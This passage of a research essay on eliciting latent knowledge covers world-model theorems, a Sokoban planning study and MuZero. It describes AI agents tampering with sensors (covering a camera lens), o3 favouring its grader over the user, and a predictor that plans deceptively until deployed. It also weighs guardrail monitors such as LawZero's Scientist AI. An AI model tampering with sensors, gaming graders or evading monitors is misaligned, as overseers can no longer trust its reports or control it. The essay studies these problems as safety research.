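and the agent should switch from silence to the alarm when this passes one half. If it switches at *q* = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625*p* = 0.5, so the agent is acting as though *p* is 0.2.

This is encouraging for ELK. If the reward depends on what the camera shows, the diamond, the lens and anything in front of the lens all affect the reward. An agent that copes with changes to each of them must have learned how they are connected. But training against ordinary burglars doesn't require an agent to cope with changes to the camera. The theorem also doesn't cover decisions that change the environment, such as sliding a picture in front of the lens, although Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases.

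### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that do change their environment. They assume the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability of each outcome stays the same over time.
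- The agent accepts goals as instructions. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each asking for some state or action now, next or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer.
- For every goal with up to *n* subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.
- The agent doesn't choose its actions at random.

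The theorem makes no assumption about how developers built or trained the agent. Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

*|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

so the estimate improves as the agent handles longer goals or succeeds more often.

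The method is to offer the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the lens is either clear or covered. The action "slide" covers a clear lens 70% of the time and otherwise jams, while "retract" always clears the lens. The lens starts out covered, so the agent's first move can serve purely as a signal. Researchers give the agent the goal of either starting with "slide" and then having at most *k* of its next 10 attempts to cover a clear lens succeed, or starting with "retract" and then having more than *k* succeed. The agent must make all 10 attempts either way and can't influence how many succeed, so it should signal whichever outcome is more likely.

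| *k* | Chance that at most *k* succeed | Chance that more than *k* succeed | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Retract |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Retract |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Slide |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Slide |

The best agent switches to "slide" at *k* = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.7. This is exactly right because the true chance is a multiple of a tenth, as any estimate from ten attempts must be. An agent that guarantees only half the best possible chance of success (*δ* = 0.5) might switch anywhere from 6 to 8, giving an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Ten attempts make a goal with 21 subgoals, for which the theorem's error bound is 0.14 for the best agent and 0.20 for the weaker one.

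Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With a goal-depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as they increased the agent's experience from 500 to 10,000 steps. The method worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But the agent planned with an explicit model it had learned from experience, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a world model from an agent that has one, but isn't evidence that training on reward alone produces one.

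### What a capable agent can still ignore

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about its next step. To cover a clear lens in one move, such an agent needs to know only that "slide" is more likely to work than "retract", and it would make the same choice whether "slide" worked 70% of the time or 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal short-sighted agent put no limits on what the transition probabilities could be. The theorem also assumes competence at many different goals, so it doesn't cover an agent trained for a single purpose, such as keeping a diamond on the camera feed.

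Capable agents can ignore rare events too. When betting on whether an outcome will happen in ten attempts, the best agent bets that it won't if its probability is below about 7% per attempt. So the agent would make the same choices whether a picture had a 1% chance of tearing or no chance. With longer goals, smaller probabilities would affect its choices, but for any limited goal length, an imperfect agent may not have to learn about some unlikely events.

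Real agents seldom see the complete state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that see only part of it and may act at random. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The agent only has to know which bet is better and signal it. There is no time limit, so it can then move at random until it has made all the attempts.

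Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A reward for what the camera shows is a goal of this kind.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what an agent that sees only part of its environment has to remember. In each test, the agent bets on whether a particular observation will follow specified actions. Suppose the camera shows a diamond after two different histories, but the diamond is really there only after the first, while after the second a picture hides an empty pedestal. If the test is to retract the picture and look, the chance of seeing a diamond might be 95% after the first history and 5% after the second. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories has to make the same bet after both, so it will often lose.

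Nayebi's theorem puts a lower limit on how much it loses, measured as the fraction of the best possible success rate that it gives up:

*average loss ≥ (q / 2) × 4γ / (1 + 2γ)*

*γ* is how far the two probabilities are from one half (0.45 here), and *q* is how often the agent meets a pair of histories that its memory merges, together with a test that exposes the difference. If every test is like this one, the agent loses at least 47%. If only one in a hundred is, the minimum loss falls to about 0.5%, and an agent could do very well overall without remembering that a picture is covering the lens. If no test exposes the difference, the agent doesn't need to remember it.

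Developers could use this by giving an agent many tasks that require it to uncover the lens and look at the pedestal. These tasks would train the agent to keep track of the fact developers want to ask about, without developers having to label that fact.

### Recoverable from behaviour, but not yet reportable

When Richens and colleagues write that an agent "contains" a world model, they mean that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices across many hypothetical goals. ELK requires a reporter that can say what the agent knows about its current situation, and the agent's activations in that situation needn't contain everything that could be reconstructed from its choices across many goals. If researchers set *k* = 2 in the two-state example, the agent only has to work out that more than two successes are likely, which is true whenever "slide" works more than about 26% of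 the time. Its activations on that occasion needn't contain the 70% figure. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its world model or support deeper claims about what it knows.

They nevertheless suggest that extracting world models could help people oversee agents that know more than they do, and cite ARC's report on this problem. A recovered model could do part of a reporter's job. Before anyone carried out a plan, the vault's owner could feed it into the model and calculate the chance that the lens would end up covered.

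The number of questions is one obstacle. Even the small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and a real building or software project has far more. Someone also has to describe the states in terms that the agent understands the same way they do, so the method assumes no ontology mismatch.

The most serious obstacle for ELK is that the guarantee depends on the agent being good at achieving goals about the true state of the world. To train an agent to keep the diamond on the pedestal, or to confirm that it can, people have to check whether the diamond is there. If they check with the camera, the agent may have learned to make the camera show a diamond whenever someone asks it to keep the diamond in place. From its bets, the owner would then recover an accurate model of what the camera will show and could easily mistake it for a model of the vault, much as people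 can mistake a human simulator's answers for honest ones.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Looking inside an agent avoids some of these difficulties. Jenner and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that a chess-playing network looks ahead, though they didn't test for a wider ability to plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues tested for this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so thinking ahead helps. Their agent learned from 250 million steps of play and had no component trained to predict the board. It ran three rounds of internal computation before each move.

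Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They could label these facts by watching what the agent went on to do. Linear probes that read only the 32 activations for a square in one layer predicted both facts much better than probes that read the board itself. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent used the extra computation to improve a plan. In some cases, the decoded plan began as an obvious but impossible route and changed to a longer one that worked.

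To check that the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short solution and a long one. They then added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent represent the short route as one it would never take and the long route as the one it would take. The table compares how often the agent solved the level by the long route with these directions added and with random directions of a similar size added instead.

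| What the edit changed | Layer | Probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's own path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's own path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that reward alone can teach an agent to represent the consequences of its actions. Although an agent outputs only one move at a time, an owner who can read its plan from its activations can question the plan before the agent carries it out. This partly restores an advantage of the vault's predictor.

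The results are less informative about hidden facts. The Sokoban agent sees the whole board and earns its reward by getting the boxes onto the targets, so it benefits from representing where the boxes will go. The researchers could also check every label. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

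### Models that keep only what affects reward

Some agents contain a learned model that nobody trained to predict observations. MuZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind published in 2020, searches through possible moves using a learned model of its environment. Its designers trained this model to predict the reward, the value of a position (how much reward to expect from there on) and which moves the search would favour. Roughly,

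*loss = sum over future steps of (reward error + value error + policy error)*

with no term for what the board will look like. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the same values as the real environment for the policies they care about, even if it gets other things wrong.

Suppose we change the vault so that the camera films both the pedestal and a door behind it, and the reward depends only on whether the pedestal appears to hold a diamond. Under one plan, the diamond is replaced with a perfect fake and a thief carries the real one out through the door. A model trained to predict the footage has to predict that the thief will appear at the door, so it has to keep track of the thief. A value-equivalent model can treat this night exactly like one without a theft, because the reward is the same in both cases, now and later. The footage model would therefore contain evidence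 about whether there had been a thief, but the value-equivalent model might not.

This follows from the training objective, but an actual MuZero network may still keep facts it doesn't need. Agents can also plan skillfully without an explicit model. Bush and colleagues cite work in which agents of the type they studied outperformed MuZero at Sokoban. The distinction between predictors and policies is also becoming less clear. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes models that predict future observations and actions together, and training an agent this way would encourage it to keep track of the thief.

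### Tampering without knowing it

An agent may therefore tamper with a sensor without representing that it is doing so, like the controller that learned to slide a picture in front of the lens as a routine response to the alarm. If the owner asked whether anything was wrong with the camera, an honest reporter would say no. ARC wouldn't count this answer as a failure, because the agent didn't know of a better one. So even a perfect solution to ELK wouldn't protect the owner from this kind of tampering.

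One can object that ARC is mainly worried about tampering that nobody has seen before. An agent that successfully tampers with an unfamiliar camera on its first attempt can't have learned how by trial and error on that camera. It probably needs a model of how the camera works, and the theorems support this for agents that succeed across a wide enough range of changes to their sensors. The objection is strongest for very capable agents, which are the ones ARC had in mind. It is weaker when the new camera resembles many that the agent has already tampered with, because a habit learned on those may carry over.

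Even an agent that understands the camera may not know what happened to the diamond. Once a reliable picture covers the lens, the diamond's location no longer affects the reward, so the agent doesn't need to track it. The owner might then get an informed answer about whether something is in front of the lens, but not about whether the diamond is still there.

Researchers could test whether an agent acts from habit or knowledge by moving the camera and telling the agent its new position. An agent acting from habit would still slide the picture to the old position, while one that understands the sensor would put the picture somewhere new or find another trick. An agent that adapts to several such changes probably has knowledge that a reporter could find. Failure to adapt wouldn't rule out that knowledge, since an agent can have a good world model and plan badly with it.

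Language-model agents are harder to classify, because their training on text could help them recognise tampering that they first learned as a habit. Further reinforcement learning might add to what they learned from text, overwrite it or leave it unused. In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, o3 increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over the user's, which suggests that training can at least make an agent rely more on what it knows about its grader. There may be little direct evidence on what happens to the rest of an agent's knowledge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate agents' environments, observes that research on language-model agents has focused almost entirely on their policies.

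Habitual tampering is easier to study in one respect. A routine becomes a habit by earning reward many times, so the training records should contain many examples of it. Developers can search those records for tampering without questioning the agent, provided people can recognise it.

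## Would building a separate predictor restore the original setup?

Developers could build systems that separate predicting from acting, as the SmartVault does. One option is an agent that chooses its actions by consulting a model trained only to predict observations. Another is a predictor that takes no actions, which people would use to check agents.

### Agents that plan with a learned model

An agent of the first kind uses its model to predict what the sensors will show after each of several candidate action sequences, then rates the predictions. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, looks at the result and plans again. ARC's vault example works the same way, but without the replanning.

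*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach model-based. It says the approach dominates in games and simulated environments where the agent starts with a model of the world, but has generally done less well where the agent must learn one. Only learned models raise the ELK problem in full, because people can inspect rules they wrote themselves. Researchers are also building learned world models, such as Qwen-AgentWorld, for language-model agents.

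A learned model helps with ELK only if it is trained to predict observations, and MuZero's is not. If developers also train the model on reward, it may learn to favor some plans over others.

It isn't clear whether anyone has trained a question-answering reporter on such an agent's world model. Roger and colleagues' tampering detectors come close because they read a model trained to predict measurements, but that model wasn't part of an agent.

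### Scientist AI

The best-developed proposal for a predictor that never acts is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues set out in 2025. It has a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Each theory gets a weight proportional to

*2^(−length of the theory in bits) × P(data | theory)*

and the system averages the theories' predictions using these weights.

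Suppose two theories explain the vault's footage equally well. In one, the diamond is on the pedestal. In the other, the diamond is gone and a picture covers the lens. The second theory takes two more bits to describe, so it gets a quarter of the first one's weight, and the system reports a 20% chance that the diamond is gone. A system that committed to the best theory would report that the diamond was safe.

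According to Bengio and colleagues, an agent must have intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals to be dangerous. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence, very little ability to affect the world, and no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the requirement that it have no goals into a training rule called consequence invariance. Developers may not reward a predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens when people act on its answers, but they may add those events to the data for a later training run.

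The same paper describes how the predictor could check an agent's proposed action, or one of its own answers. It estimates the probability of harm, *p*, if the system goes ahead, and the probability, *p₀*, if it does nothing. The system withholds the action when

*ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α*

where *α* is a threshold that people set. An action that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% scores about 2.3, so the system would block it if *α* were 2 and allow it if *α* were 3.

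### "The guard wrote it" and "it is true"

A base model trained on the night guard's log learns to predict what guards write. Scientist AI's developers would rewrite the log before training, in a step called contextualization. They would turn each record into either a factual observation, such as a measurement or a program's output, or a communication act, which states who said what and when. The midnight entry would become "At midnight, the guard wrote that the diamond was in place," which is true whether or not the diamond was there.

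"The diamond was in place at midnight" is then a separate statement, and nobody has observed whether it is true. A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. When the record contains a claim, one of the proposed statements must be that the claim is true. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the statements help explain the records.

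In the earlier example, a good predictor would assign a 99% probability to the diamond being gone and a 94% probability to the guard writing that it was in place. Users can ask a base model to continue the log, which elicits the second probability. With Scientist AI, the two questions are worded differently, so users don't have to find a truthful character for it to imitate. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to rely on facts because one fact can explain what many people say in many places.

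This depends on labelling the records correctly. "The camera recorded an image of a diamond" is a measurement, while "the diamond is on the pedestal" is a conclusion someone drew from it. If contextualization marked that conclusion as a fact in a case of tampering, the predictor would learn the same mistake that undermines ARC's baseline strategy. The rule is to treat a record as a communication act unless it is a direct measurement or has been proven, and Bengio and colleagues accept that a few errors may get through. They specify what contextualization must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

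### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. By late 2026 it had published much theory but no trained Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero described as essential to training and evaluating the core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' systems.

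The experiments that LawZero lists use existing language models. In one, researchers disturbed a model's activations at a single sentence, by blanking some of them out or adding random noise, and asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This is modest evidence that a model can report a fact about its own activations that the text doesn't contain, but the experiment doesn't test the Scientist AI design.

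The first guardrail may also differ from the system that the theory describes. The 2025 plan was to make a short-term guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, so the guardrail would start out with that model's habits of imitating people. The full system was to be trained from scratch later so that it wouldn't inherit those habits.

### Which advantages return

The table compares the two designs on the four advantages of the vault's predictor.

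| Advantage | Agent that plans with a learned model of its observations | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loss covers whatever affects observations | Yes | For the observations in its records |
| No stake in the plan | Yes, unless developers also train the model on reward | Yes |
| People can question a plan first | Yes | Yes, if they can put the plan into statements |
| Separate place for a reporter | Yes | No |

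Scientist AI lacks the last advantage because, in the 2026 version, the same network predicts the records and answers the questions. The design relies on the wording of a question to elicit the facts, rather than on a second network trained to read the first.

### Which fact does a sentence name?

The impossibility theorem concerns training that favors neither an honest system nor one that simulates its evaluator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* applies the theorem to Scientist AI too.

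LawZero's paper doesn't discuss the theorem, but the design it describes suggests a reply. Nobody rates the predictor's answers, so it has no evaluator to simulate. The training objective must also have exactly one optimum for every question the system can receive, including questions nobody can check. That optimum is the correctly weighted average of the theories. Training that reached it would distinguish an honest predictor from a simulator.

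Giving probabilities instead of definite answers is not enough to avoid the theorem's difficulty. Under some scoring rules, forecasters do best by stating their real probabilities, but the person applying the rule has to know what happened, and nobody knows that for a latent fact.

The reply also assumes that the optimum connects each sentence to the right fact. A predictor trained on logs that continue until morning could learn that it needs separate variables for where the diamond is and what the guard believes. It still has to learn which of these "the diamond is in place" refers to. Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong meaning would have to fit every paraphrase, translation, contradiction and measurement that involves the sentence, and that a theory containing such a meaning would usually be longer than one with the right meaning.

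This argument works well against crude substitutes. The guard's belief is a bad candidate, since later records show that guards are sometimes wrong. "What a thorough investigation would conclude" is a much better one, because it matches the truth in every case that people have settled. A predictor in which the sentence had this meaning would be a human simulator.

If the data support more than one meaning, the predictor is supposed to stay uncertain between them. Suppose that under the honest meaning there is a 99% chance that the diamond has gone, that under the investigator's meaning the chance is 5%, and that both fit the records equally well. What the system reports then depends on how much longer the honest theory is. (These figures are invented.)

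| Extra bits the honest theory needs | Weight on the honest theory | Reported chance that the diamond has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 11% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

An owner who rejects any plan with more than a 10% chance of theft would be safe in the top two rows. So averaging over theories improves on choosing one reporter, as long as honest translation is only slightly more complicated than simulation. In ARC's counterexamples, honest translation is far more complicated, and the average is almost the same as the simulator's answer.

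Scientist AI could build its theories from statements in human language, which would keep honest translation simple. But Bengio and colleagues also allow theories written as computer code of any length. A long enough program might predict the footage very well using variables that nobody has named, which would bring back the ontology mismatch.

They acknowledge that their design only partly solves ELK, because the network may hold beliefs that it can't express as statements. They suggest testing whether the predictor gives different answers to "someone claimed X" and "X is true", and whether its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. A harder test would be to simulate a vault, include tampering that no simulated person ever discovers, train a small version of the predictor on the vault's records, and ask it where the diamond is.

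### A planner inside the predictor

A strong predictor might plan internally, like ARC's imagined paperclip maximiser, which forecasts honestly until people deploy it. Bengio and colleagues reply that to cause serious harm, such a planner would have to underestimate danger very badly, or do so consistently over many related questions. They argue that few possible predictors do this and that training gives no reward for it. They prove, under stated conditions, that

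*P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, before training favours some over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, calls the chance of producing a dangerous system extremely small under these conditions. But nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real network. A planner with one simple goal could produce all the coordinated errors at once, so they may be more likely than a count of possible errors suggests. If gradient descent tends to find such planners because they also predict well, *C* could be large. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely when training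 never rewards consequences, and they argue that *C* is small but don't prove it.

The bound also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. One such mistake about the lens could cause the owner to lose the diamond.

The Explainer, when used, provides a further check. The predictor gives each statement in an explanation a probability, and those probabilities affect the answer, so an explanation that sounds good but doesn't support the conclusion should increase the training loss. An ordinary chain of thought has no such penalty. But the predictor can also answer without the Explainer, which leaves no explanation to inspect.

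### The cost of separation

ARC wanted a solution that needs only slightly more resources than an ordinary system. Bengio and colleagues claim that their predictor needn't lose any of a language model's predictive ability. Someone could recover a language model's forecast by asking the predictor for the probability that a text continues with each possible next word. This shows that the predictor could in principle contain the same information, but the researchers haven't tested whether training would put it there.

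Even if the predictor can match a language model, it may cost more to train and run. The full design doesn't start from an existing language model, so LawZero can't reuse the training that other companies have paid for. Using explanations also takes more computation than answering directly. Suppose the system samples 20 explanations with ten statements each. It would evaluate 200 statements before averaging the results, whereas a direct answer takes one evaluation. A guardrail might have to do this for every action an agent proposes.

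A cheaper, weaker guardrail could miss what a strong agent is doing. Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hopes a demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at that scale. A less capable guardrail could still be useful if it detected its own uncertainty and blocked plans it couldn't interpret, but it would then block many of the complex plans the owner wanted an AI system for.

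A guardrail can match the agent's general ability and still lack the agent's knowledge. In the vault example, the planner uses the predictor's forecasts to choose plans, so it is unlikely to exploit a trick the predictor can't foresee. But an agent trained separately may have spent millions of attempts learning how one make of camera fails. If Scientist AI's data includes none of that experience, the predictor could honestly report a low risk of tampering while the agent slides the picture in front of the camera.
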